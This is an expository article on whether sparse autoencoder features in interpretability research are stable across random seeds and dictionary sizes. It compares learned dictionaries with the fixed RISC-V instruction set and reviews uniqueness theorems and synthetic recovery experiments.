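# Do sparse autoencoders learn a stable vocabulary? How their features depend on random seed and dictionary size

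## Fixed instruction sets and learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one. For every token of text or patch of an image, the larger network computes a long vector of numbers, called an *activation*, at each of its layers. The SAE learns a large set of directions, called a *dictionary*, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. People can often name the kind of input for which a given direction is used, such as adverbs of frequency or percent signs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that a person can follow. Its users treat the dictionary as a vocabulary for describing what the network represents.

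A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary in training, so the entries change if training starts from different random weights or uses a larger dictionary. This may hardly matter for a quick look inside a network, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to record what entry 1817 does and have a colleague find the same thing next year. Engineers who take apart ordinary software have a fixed vocabulary, the processor's instruction set, which gives a standard for judging learned dictionaries.

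### The instruction set as a contract

A compiled program is a string of bits, and an instruction set architecture (ISA) specifies the effect of each pattern of bits on the processor. RISC-V is an open ISA that RISC-V International maintains. The manual's *Introduction* describes the ISA as an interface to many implementations rather than the design of a particular chip. So chip designers may arrange the circuits however they like, provided each pattern has its specified effect, and people who write compilers or analyse programs may rely on that effect without looking at the circuits.

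Take the 32-bit word 0x00500093. Written out in binary and cut at the places the specification lays down, it reads as follows.

| Bits | Value | Field | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31–20 | 000000000101 | immediate (a constant) | 5 |
| 19–15 | 00000 | source register | x0 |
| 14–12 | 000 | function | ADDI |
| 11–7 | 00001 | destination register | x1 |
| 6–0 | 0010011 | opcode | arithmetic on a register and a constant |

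In RISC-V International's instruction listing, the only row that combines this opcode with function bits 000 is ADDI, "add immediate". RISC-V's reference entry *addi* (2024) gives the operation as X[rd] = X[rs1] + imm, which adds the constant to the source register and stores the result in the destination register. The word therefore means "addi x1, x0, 5". Because register x0 always holds zero (RISC-V International, *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1*), the instruction puts the number 5 in register x1.

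A disassembler, the program that turns machine code back into readable instructions, does just this. In the source code of one RISC-V decoder on docs.rs, a documentation site for software libraries, function bits 000 within the relevant opcode group lead to a single line that returns "Addi". Two correct disassemblers must agree on what 0x00500093 means, even if they were written independently, because the instruction set fixes its meaning. They may still print different names for the same operation. An ADDI with a constant of zero is also called MV ("move"), and ADDI x0, x0, 0 is also called NOP ("no operation").

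The instruction set manual leaves the behaviour of reserved bit patterns unspecified. It also sets aside some patterns for vendors to define, so a disassembler needs the vendor's own table to read those. The ADD pattern adds 32-bit numbers in the 32-bit base set and 64-bit numbers in the 64-bit one, so the reader must know which base set applies. However, the manual identifies each of these cases.

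Designers add instructions to RISC-V through extensions, and standard extensions may not use the same encodings in conflicting ways. RISC-V International's *Specification States* allows no changes to an extension after it is ratified, so anyone who wants a change must propose a new extension. For the January 2026 edition of the manual, RISC-V International's *Preface* lists one addition, a set of memory-ordering instructions. The 32-bit base set stays at version 2.1, so a disassembler from before that edition still reads 0x00500093 correctly.

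The instruction set became fixed when people agreed to stop changing it and built processors to match. According to the same preface, the designers moved instructions around in early drafts and changed the encoding of an atomic swap to make room for another instruction. As late as 2019 they redefined the floating-point minimum and maximum, although an earlier edition had labelled the floating-point extension "frozen".

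### What a network offers in place of the table

In June 2022, before SAEs were applied to language models, Olah compared neural networks to compiled programs in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In his comparison, a network's parameters correspond to the program's binary code, its architecture to the processor that runs the code, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or a direction in activation space to a variable.

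On this mapping, a network does have something like a known instruction set. The architecture fixes the arithmetic, so two researchers with the same weights and the same input will compute the same activations, up to rounding. But they don't have the table of variables. As Olah points out, the statement y = x + 5 means little to someone who does not know what x and y hold. Reverse engineers of ordinary software also rarely have the variable names, so they must work out how to divide memory into variables and then what each one stands for. A disassembler lets people agree on the operations but leaves much of the interpretation still to do. An SAE dictionary is an attempt at this later, harder job of finding and interpreting the variables.

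Software is easier to divide into meaningful parts than a network is. Most bytes in memory hold one thing, partly because processors have operations that act on whole bytes. The nearest equivalent in a network is the neuron, a single coordinate of the activation at layers where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. That function gives some reason to expect *features* (here, properties that the network itself represents) to line up with neurons, and some do. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and no single description fits them.

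*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways a neuron can come to respond to more than one feature. As an example of the first, suppose a network stores two features along two perpendicular directions, one per neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but no information is lost. To restore the original arrangement, an analyst would only need to find the right angle to rotate them back.

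In *superposition*, which is worse, the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores only the difference, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, −1 means only the second, and 0 means neither. The code fails only when both are present, because that also gives 0. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, the code fails on one input in ten thousand. A network can tolerate that error rate, but an analyst who expects one variable per coordinate will misread the code.

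Standard methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they cannot give every feature its own entry if features outnumber dimensions. In that case the dictionary has to be *overcomplete*, with more entries than dimensions. Nobody knows how many features a trained network has, and the number depends partly on what counts as a feature. Olah found the word surprisingly hard to define. If any function of the input qualifies, then a detector for "car or cat" is as good a feature as a detector for cars, which seems wrong. Olah leaned towards defining features as the "independent units" into which a representation breaks down, but admitted that the phrase is fuzzy. The person training an SAE therefore has to pick a dictionary size without a known count to match, whereas the RISC-V manual lists 40 instructions for its 32-bit base set.

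### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

An SAE has two halves. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe them as follows. An encoder, with matrix *E*, turns an activation **x**, with *n* numbers, into a longer list **f**(**x**) of *m* numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder, with matrix *D*, turns that list back into an approximation of **x**:

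$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_D$$

The function σ removes negative values and keeps most entries at zero. Each of the *m* entries is called a *latent*. A latent has a detector, which is one row of the encoder matrix, and a direction, which is one column of the decoder matrix and is also called its decoder vector. The dictionary is the full set of decoder vectors, and *m* is its *width*. We use "latent" for what the SAE has learned to distinguish it from a feature of the network, which a latent may or may not capture.

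Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets **b** to make this loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{f}) + \alpha\,A$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs add the last term to revive latents that have stopped firing. The loss does not depend on what the latents mean or on what the network later does with the activation, so any meaning people find in the latents is a by-product of sparse reconstruction.

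The main designs differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and uses the sum of the latent activations (the L1 norm) as its penalty *S*.
- A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because it keeps the *k* largest values on each input and zeroes the rest.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same cut across a whole batch of inputs during training, so that some inputs can use more latents than others, and switches to a fixed threshold afterwards.
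- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes whatever falls below it, and penalises the number of active latents.

The number of latents active on one input is *k* in a TopK SAE. For the other designs researchers report its average, L0.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let the dictionary have three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and let the matching detectors be (1, −0.75), (−1, 1) and (0, 1.25), with all offsets at zero. Now feed in the activation (2.2, 1.6). The detectors give 1.0, −0.6 and 2.0. The negative value becomes zero, which leaves two active latents, and the decoder adds up their contributions:

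1.0 × (1, 0) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

The reconstruction is exact, and the L1 penalty is 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0. With other detectors, the same dictionary could have produced 2.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), which is also exact and uses two latents. Its penalty is 3.8, so the loss of a ReLU SAE favors the first decomposition. The loss of a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 is the same for both, at least on this activation alone. Real training averages over many activations, which rules out many alternatives. The theory of dictionary learning addresses whether it rules out all but one.

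If the dictionary is widened to include a fourth direction pointing at (2.2, 1.6), one latent with a value of about 2.72 can replace two, and the penalty falls again. When all directions have length 1, this kind of replacement never raises the penalty, because the length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths. If the two original directions represented separate properties, the new one represents only their co-occurrence, but using it still lowers the loss when that combination is common enough to justify a dictionary entry.

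### Matching latents before comparing dictionaries

Swapping the first and third latents in the example, with each detector and direction kept together, leaves every output unchanged because the sum has the same terms in a different order. Three latents can be ordered in six ways and *m* latents in *m*! ways, and every ordering describes the same SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) start from the observation that a shuffled copy of an SAE has exactly the same features as the original, even though the two would seem to have little in common if their weights were compared number by number.

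A latent's number therefore carries no information about what the latent represents. In one pair of SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, latent 1817 of the first and latent 66 of the second both fire on adverbs such as "often". Their vectors are nearly parallel, but their numbers are unrelated. By contrast, an opcode such as 0010011 identifies a fixed entry whose meaning is public.

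Researchers must pair up the latents of two dictionaries before they can check whether the dictionaries agree. The usual measure of similarity is the *decoder cosine*, the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. One can match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several latents can then end up with the same partner. Paulo and Belrose instead use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. If one dictionary is a shuffled copy of the other, this recovers the original order and gives an average cosine of 1.

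After pairing, researchers commonly call a latent *shared* if its cosine with its partner is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. This threshold would be lax in the toy example, where (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.8 and would count as the same entry. But real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.04 in size, so 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance, though it is still well below 1, the value for identical directions.

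The decoder cosine also doesn't measure the detectors, so two latents could in principle push in the same direction while firing on different inputs. Leask and colleagues checked this on two SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents, trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the decoder cosine closely tracked the similarity of the latents' activations (R² = 0.87). Paulo and Belrose also require the detectors to match.

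Dictionaries can differ harmlessly in scale as well as in order. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a detector's output and halving its decoder vector leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Training recipes normally remove this freedom by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. Any differences that remain after the entries are paired and rescaled are differences in the entries themselves.

### What a reference vocabulary has to pass

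Some of the people who developed these methods hoped for very little disagreement between dictionaries. According to Leask and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic conjectured in 2023 that an SAE might identify a set of "true features" once its dictionary was large enough. Elhage and colleagues had already written in 2022 of a method that could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Olah suggested in 2023 that this might let people check that "a model will never lie". Such a guarantee needs a complete list of features, since a missing feature for lying would invalidate it. Paulo and Belrose quote both passages and observe that they seem to presuppose a single objective decomposition of the network that an SAE can uncover. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, had questioned the underlying picture in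 *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024).

A committee could establish a shared vocabulary by picking one trained SAE, freezing it and asking everyone to cite its latents by number. This would provide a fixed table like RISC-V's, but RISC-V is also stable because engineers build processors to conform to its table. Nobody built the network to conform to a dictionary, so a frozen dictionary could still describe it badly. The hope for "true features" was that training would discover a dictionary that matches the network.

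Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, and each of these properties can be tested.

If an SAE's dictionary is unique, retraining the SAE with a different *seed* should produce the same entries. The seed is the number that sets the SAE's random starting weights and, in some studies, the order of its training data. Once the latents from the two runs are matched, each should have a close partner, but Paulo and Belrose found that many do not.

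A disassembler can report an unknown instruction when it reads a pattern outside its table, but an SAE has no equivalent way to report a feature missing from its dictionary. A feature without its own latent either increases the reconstruction error somewhat or is partly represented by other latents, and the output doesn't identify the missing feature in either case.

In an atomic dictionary, no entry is made of other entries. Leask and colleagues illustrate how an SAE can fail to be atomic with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A wider SAE may instead learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", because then only one has to be active. Instruction sets are not atomic either, since the 32-bit base set can emulate almost any of the extensions. This is harmless because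 the specification fixes which combinations get their own instruction. In a learned dictionary, the composite entries depend on the data, the width and the sparsity setting, and a reference vocabulary should not depend on such training choices.

The comparison with instruction sets suggests two further requirements. The first is that an entry should keep the same meaning whatever else is in the dictionary. ADDI still means addition when an extension offers a more specialised way to add. But a latent for words beginning with L can fail to activate on "lion" because a latent for that word activates instead, which researchers call *feature absorption*. Anyone who then takes the general latent's inactivity to mean that the word doesn't begin with L will be wrong, and the latent's label doesn't show the exception.

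Finally, old entries should survive when new ones arrive. RISC-V International guarantees this by ratification. Researchers, however, normally train a wider SAE from scratch, and a broad latent from the smaller dictionary may be replaced by several narrower ones (*feature splitting*). It is then unclear which new latent a finding about the old one applies to.

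## Theory and synthetic tests of whether a dictionary is unique

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries for two reasons. Several dictionaries may fit the activations equally well, or only one may fit and training may miss it. *Dictionary learning* is the general problem of finding a set of directions so that each data point can be rebuilt from only a few of them. Mathematicians worked out conditions under which the solution is unique years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Interpretability researchers have since trained SAEs on synthetic activations, which they build from features they choose so that they can check whether training finds them.

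### Two features in a plane

Suppose a network has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each activation contains exactly one of them at some strength. The activations then lie on two lines through the origin. If a dictionary with two entries rebuilds every activation from a single entry, it must have one entry along each line, because an entry along one line cannot produce a point on the other. Every successful training run must therefore find the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the entries.

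If both features are active on every input, with strengths that vary freely and may be negative, the activations fill the plane. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane can reconstruct every point in it, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) work as well as the true pair, as does any rotation of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A limit of two active entries rules out none of these pairs, because the space has only two dimensions. If strengths cannot be negative, the activations fill only the wedge between the true directions, but any pair of directions that encloses the wedge still works.

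A feature can be identifiable even if it never occurs alone. For example, if there are three features in three-dimensional space and two are active at a time, the activations lie on three planes, one for each pair of features. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. The directions of features 2 and 3 can be found the same way.

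### The uniqueness theorem and how much data it needs

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this geometry into a general theorem. Call a list of latent activations a *code*, and call the code *k*-sparse if at most *k* of its values are non-zero. A dictionary *D* satisfies the *spark condition* at sparsity *k* if two different *k*-sparse codes never produce the same activation:

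$$D\mathbf{f} = D\mathbf{f}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{f} = \mathbf{f}' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } \mathbf{f}, \mathbf{f}'$$

The difference between two *k*-sparse codes has at most 2*k* non-zero values, so the condition holds exactly when no decoder vector in any group of 2*k* is a weighted sum of the others. The earlier toy dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) meets it at *k* = 1 but not at *k* = 2, because the third vector is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. This is why the activation (2.2, 1.6) had two exact decompositions.

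Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition once the space has at least 2*k* dimensions. However, checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies it is NP-hard, and no efficient method is known.

Suppose that the true dictionary has *m* entries and satisfies the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer's theorem then guarantees that a suitable set of

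$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

Given a suitable set of *k*-sparse codes, any dictionary of *m* entries that exactly rebuilds the resulting activations, using *k* entries at a time, must match the true dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries.

The formula comes from a counting argument. Suppose *k* × C(*m*, *k*) activations all use exactly the same set of *k* features, where C(*m*, *k*) is the bracketed number. A rival dictionary has only C(*m*, *k*) possible sets of active entries, so at least *k* of these activations must use the same set in that dictionary. If the activations are varied enough, those *k* points determine a *k*-dimensional subspace that both sets must span. Repeating this for every set of *k* features matches the subspaces of the two dictionaries, and the intersections of these subspaces isolate single directions, as the planes did.

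With *m* = 16 and *k* = 3 there are 560 sets of features, and the argument needs 1,680 activations for each, or 940,800 in total. SAEs used on language models are far wider. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and *k* = 40 on 512 million tokens from a small language model. The formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ activations for that configuration.

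The theorem gives a sufficient number of activations, but far fewer might be enough. If the strengths are random rather than chosen for the worst case, Hillar and Sommer require only *k* + 1 activations per set of features, or 2,240 in the small example. With 4,096 latents, the total is still about 10⁹⁸ activations.

Garfinkle and Hillar also show that not every combination has to occur. It is enough, roughly, that each feature is the only one common to all the combinations that contain it. Sixteen well-chosen combinations can replace the 560, for a total of 17,936 activations. But the number of activations needed for each combination still grows with C(*m*, *k*), so this bound is also too large to meet in practice at realistic widths. The condition on combinations would fail if a network's features for thunder and lightning were always active together, and more data of the same kind would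 not help.

These theorems compare dictionaries of a given size and sparsity, but the person training an SAE has to guess both. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) let both vary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the true features combine in all possible ways with freely varying strengths, and that the true dictionary and the one compared with it both satisfy a somewhat stronger version of the spark condition. Under these assumptions, no dictionary of any size can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer active entries than the true one, and a smaller dictionary can do so only if it uses at least twice as many active entries as the true one on some inputs.

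This seems to conflict with the earlier example of coloured shapes, where composite latents such as "blue square" halved the number of active entries. The two cases differ in whether the features' strengths vary. If blue and square each occur at a fixed strength, their sum always points the same way, so one entry can represent it. If their strengths vary independently, the sums spread over part of a plane, and no single entry can reproduce them all. An SAE may still learn the composite if its training objective allows some error.

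### Whether TopK training meets the conditions

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) adapt Hillar and Sommer's theorem to SAEs and argue that TopK training pushes SAEs towards meeting the theorem's conditions. A TopK SAE uses at most *k* latents by construction, and its loss drives the reconstruction error towards zero. For the spark condition, they rely on a *round trip*, which decodes a *k*-sparse code into an activation, encodes that activation, and checks whether this recovers the original code.

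If the encoder always recovers a *k*-sparse code from the activation it decodes to, the spark condition holds. Suppose that two different *k*-sparse codes, **f** and **f**′, decoded to the same activation. The encoder gives only one output for that activation, so it could not recover both codes.

Song and colleagues then show that the round trip works if the SAE rebuilds every training activation exactly and every *k*-sparse code is the encoding of some training activation. A finite training set cannot meet the second condition because there are infinitely many such codes. Song and colleagues suggest approximating it with diverse data.

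The usual encoder creates a further problem because, up to the TopK step, it is a linear map plus an offset. For the round trip to work on every set of two or more latents, each detector must give exactly 1 for its own decoder vector and exactly 0 for every other one, so that active latents don't change each other's values. With 16 latents and eight-dimensional activations, the encoder and decoder matrices would have to multiply to the 16 × 16 identity matrix, which has rank 16, but their product has rank at most eight. So the round trip cannot hold for all *k*-sparse codes in an overcomplete SAE with this encoder. Song and colleagues' argument is a reason to expect TopK training to help, but it does not provide a guarantee for standard TopK SAEs.

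Real reconstructions are also inexact. Garfinkle and Hillar extend uniqueness to this case. If another dictionary reconstructs every activation to within a small error ε, each true direction lies within *C*ε of one of its entries after reordering and rescaling. *C* depends on the dictionary and the codes, and the result holds only when the error is below a certain threshold. On activations scaled to length 1, the TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, so the typical error was about 0.4 of the activation's length. Even if *C* were 1, an error of 0.4 would allow a learned entry to be about 24 degrees from the true direction.

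Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, set out what has to hold for two training runs to converge on the same features. They compare an SAE trained on a full sample with one trained on a random fraction of it, and prove that the detectors and decoder vectors of the two come together as the sample grows, up to a reordering. The proof needs four conditions:

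- Both runs have the same design, data preparation and loss.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole population of activations.
- Training approaches the lowest loss available on its sample.
- All SAEs with the lowest population loss have the same features, clearly separated from any alternative.

Researchers can use the same design and loss, and enough random data satisfies the condition on averages. The theorem depends mainly on the other two conditions. The condition on training assumes that it does not get stuck in local optima. The last condition assumes uniqueness, so the theorem cannot be evidence for it.

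In practice, the amount of training data affects how well dictionaries agree. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, Ghosh and colleagues measured the share of latents with a strict match in a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. Some disagreement between dictionaries therefore comes from training on too little data, though this comparison doesn't show how much would remain with unlimited data.

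### Where training can come to rest

Training adjusts an SAE in small steps and may stop at a *local optimum*, where no small change lowers the loss. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a condition that every local optimum must satisfy. The result applies to the loss of a ReLU SAE when the codes can take any non-negative values, not only those a particular encoder can produce.

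For two latents A and B, the condition compares the angle θ between their decoder vectors with the values that B takes while A is silent. Let *z* be B's activation and μ its average over all inputs, and suppose that B is sometimes silent. Then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

$$\frac{z}{\mu} - 1$$

on the inputs where A is silent. If B is silent on some of these inputs and exceeds twice its average on others, the range includes everything from −1 to 1, and any angle passes. Sparse features that occur independently usually meet this condition easily.

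A hierarchy of distinct latents cannot meet this condition. Suppose A is a latent for "dog" and B is a latent for "labrador". Whenever A does not fire, B does not fire either, so the expression is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two latents point in the same direction and are one entry. A local optimum of this loss therefore can't contain both a general latent and a distinct latent for a special case if the general one fires on every instance of the special case. Training has to rearrange them, for instance into latents that never fire together.

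Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violation among about 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 active latents. The same SAE violated it on French and German text and on computer code, so the test can detect failures. Passing is only weak evidence that a dictionary is unique, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a local optimum, and two runs could produce different dictionaries that both pass.

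Dorrell also shows that the best solution changes with width. As in the toy example, one added latent can replace two and lower the penalty, and a wide enough dictionary can do this for every activation. In the limit, a dictionary with one entry for each data point achieves the lowest possible loss. Such a dictionary only lists the training data, so a lower loss does not mean that a dictionary is closer to the network's features.

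Peng and colleagues reach a friendlier result for hierarchies because they limit the number of active entries rather than penalise the sum of their values. In their model, a large enough dictionary recovers latents that fire whenever the general feature is present and latents that fire on each special case. Their directions may still differ between equally good solutions. Suppose that "dog" has strength 2 and direction **a**, and "labrador" has strength 1 and direction **b**. The activation can be written in two ways:

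$$2\mathbf{a} + 1\mathbf{b} = 3\mathbf{a} + 1(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a})$$

The two entries fire on the same inputs in both versions, but the "labrador" entry points along **b** in one and along **b** − **a** in the other. Comparing decoder cosines could therefore make the dictionaries look different even though they detect the same things.

Nelson and colleagues also find that two SAEs can share a dictionary but use it differently. They prove that, for some dictionaries, for every continuous encoder there is another encoder that reconstructs just as well but activates different latents on some inputs. The two decompositions of (2.2, 1.6) are a small example.

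Nelson and colleagues trace the instability of standard SAEs to three properties. Latents can usually take only positive values, so a feature that varies in both directions needs two opposite dictionary entries. The dictionary may contain groups of entries too similar for their contributions to be told apart. And a nearly linear encoder may be unable to find the best sparse code even when the dictionary is right. They prove that the dictionary and codes are nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, the entries that occur together are distinct enough, and the data combine them in varied ways. Unlike the spark condition, theirs concerns only combinations that the SAE actually uses, so it can be measured.

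### Synthetic tests with known features

Synthetic experiments all use much the same procedure. The researcher draws a dictionary of random directions, then makes each input by picking a few of them, multiplying each by a random strength and adding the results. The researcher then trains an SAE on the sums alone. *Recovery* is the average absolute cosine between learned and true directions after one-to-one matching, and *agreement* is the same average between the learned directions of two independently trained SAEs.

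Song and colleagues used 50,000 samples in each of their main tests and compared runs that differed only in their starting weights. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) drew 100,000 samples in which some features were much more common than others, and trained with ten seeds. They measured signed rather than absolute cosines. Nelson and colleagues built synthetic data at the scale of a small language model.

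| Study | True features | Active per input | SAE | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 16, in 8 dimensions | 3 | TopK, 16 latents | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Song and colleagues | 16, in 8 dimensions | 3 | ReLU, 16 latents | 0.63 | similar |
| Song and colleagues | 80 | 8 | TopK, 160 latents | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Song and colleagues | 800 | 8 | TopK, 80 latents | 0.75 | 0.60 |
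| Wang and colleagues | 100, in 80 dimensions | 5 | TopK, 100 latents | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Nelson and colleagues | 4,096, in 768 dimensions | 40 | TopK, 4,096 latents | not reported | 0.61 |
| Nelson and colleagues | 4,096, in 768 dimensions | 40 | modified, 4,096 latents | not reported | 0.999 |

At matched size, TopK reached a recovery of 0.97, so training can find an overcomplete dictionary almost exactly. The test used 50,000 samples, far fewer than the theorem's 940,800 but far more than the 2,240 that suffice for random strengths.

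By a rough calculation, two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAE, at 0.63, recovered almost nothing. The random score is this high because random directions are not close to perpendicular in so few dimensions, and matching picks out the best pairs.

The sparsity penalty may not be the only cause. Song and colleagues drew feature strengths from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU SAE needs two opposite latents to represent a feature whose strength can be positive or negative, so it would have needed 32 latents for the whole dictionary, but it had 16. The encoder in their proof keeps the *k* values largest in magnitude, with their signs. If the TopK SAEs in the experiment did the same, they had an advantage that has little to do with the theorem.

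Nelson and colleagues also used synthetic data with both positive and negative strengths. Their plain TopK SAE, which keeps only positive values, reached a dictionary agreement of 0.61. Allowing negative values raised it to 0.94 with no other change, but the active latents of two such SAEs overlapped by only 49% on average. A slower algorithm that searched for the best code with the same dictionaries achieved 91%, so the encoder was limiting the overlap. Nelson and colleagues then switched to an encoder that refines its answer over five steps and added a penalty on dictionary entries that are too similar. Dictionary agreement rose to 0.999, and the overlap in active latents rose to 99.7%.

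#### Too many latents, or too few

Two training runs of an SAE with twice as many latents as there are true features can each find nearly all of the features and still learn different latents. Song and colleagues attribute this to *selection ambiguity*, meaning that several latents come close to the same true feature and the runs differ in which of these they learn.

Recovery also averages over only the best 80 of the 160 latents, while agreement averages over all of them. If the best 80 agreed across runs at 0.95, the other 80 would have to average about 0.59 for the overall average to be 0.77. In that case, half the dictionary would be reliable and the other half arbitrary, and nobody could tell which latents were reliable from a single SAE without knowing the true features. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee covers fewer true entries with each surplus entry in the learned dictionary, and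 at twice the true size it covers none if two or more features can be active at once.

Both scores fall when the SAE has one latent for every ten features. Even the recovery of 0.75 overstates the SAE's performance, because each latent can match any of 800 true directions. In 20 dimensions, which Song and colleagues used for closely related runs, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.67 with the closest true direction.

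Song and colleagues propose using agreement between runs as a stand-in for recovery of the true features, since only agreement can be measured on a real network. In their experiments, agreement rose and fell with recovery and was never much higher. In Wang and colleagues' test, however, TopK SAEs agreed with each other at 0.57 but matched the true features at only 0.48. Runs that share a training method can share its mistakes, so a dictionary can be reproducible without being correct.

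#### Why rare features suffer

Words in natural text have very unequal frequencies, and features probably do too. Song and colleagues imitated this by dividing 800 features into ten clusters of 80 and making the most common cluster ten times as frequent as the rarest. In an SAE with 80 latents, the number of latents for a cluster grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34, so a cluster ten times as frequent got about 22 times as many latents. By this rule, the most common cluster gets about 36 latents for its 80 features, and the rarest gets one or two.

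One SAE can therefore be too large for some parts of the data and too small for others. In a bigger test with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, latents that fired more often matched better between runs. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real language model.

Peng and colleagues give a theoretical reason. Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares over all features beyond the *m* most common. A near-optimal dictionary of size *m* recovers feature *i* whenever

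$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

for some constant *C* that does not depend on *m*. An SAE that is too small thus still learns the commonest features, provided that the rest are rare enough in total and the sparsity is right. The guarantee grows slowly with width. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, it covers a number of features proportional to the square root of *m*, so quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the guaranteed part. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share than this.

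The theorem assumes a near-optimal dictionary, so it leaves open whether training will produce one.

### The diffuse phase

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports experiments in which SAEs did not recover a known dictionary. The design comes from an open problem in Lionel Levine's research agenda, which asks when an SAE recovers such a dictionary and when it merges features that occur together. Plascencia placed 256 features in 64 dimensions and made each active on one input in 32, so that about eight were active at once. In some conditions, certain features could be active only when a "parent" feature was. Plascencia then trained ReLU SAEs with 256 or 512 latents on 262,144 samples, using 20 seeds for each of ten settings.

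None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary. Recovery required a separate latent for each of the 256 features, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to that feature. In the best setting, 3.6% of the features had such a latent. The median feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, although the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. None of the SAEs merged two features either. Plascencia calls this outcome the *diffuse phase*.

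Doubling the length of training in the most promising setting only raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Training another 3,300 SAEs with the more usual small batches, over the full range of settings, also produced no recovery, though a third of these had only 128 latents and could not have succeeded.

The problem seems to be that the learned codes were too dense. They were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, and in all ten settings the average input activated more than 64 latents in a space of 64 dimensions. At that density, sparsity no longer restricts the dictionary, as in the two-dimensional example where both features are always active. The true features were sparse enough to be unique under the theory, but the theory does not apply to the codes the SAEs learned.

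Several differences from Song and colleagues' successful test could explain the contrast. Plascencia's SAEs used the L1 penalty, which discourages large values but does not cap the number of active latents. A TopK SAE with *k* = 8 could not have produced such dense codes. Plascencia's data also had four features per dimension rather than two, with eight active rather than three, and the number active varied between inputs. The criterion was also much stricter. A single entry with a cosine below 0.95 made the whole dictionary count as a failure, and a dictionary with an average cosine of 0.97 can easily contain one.

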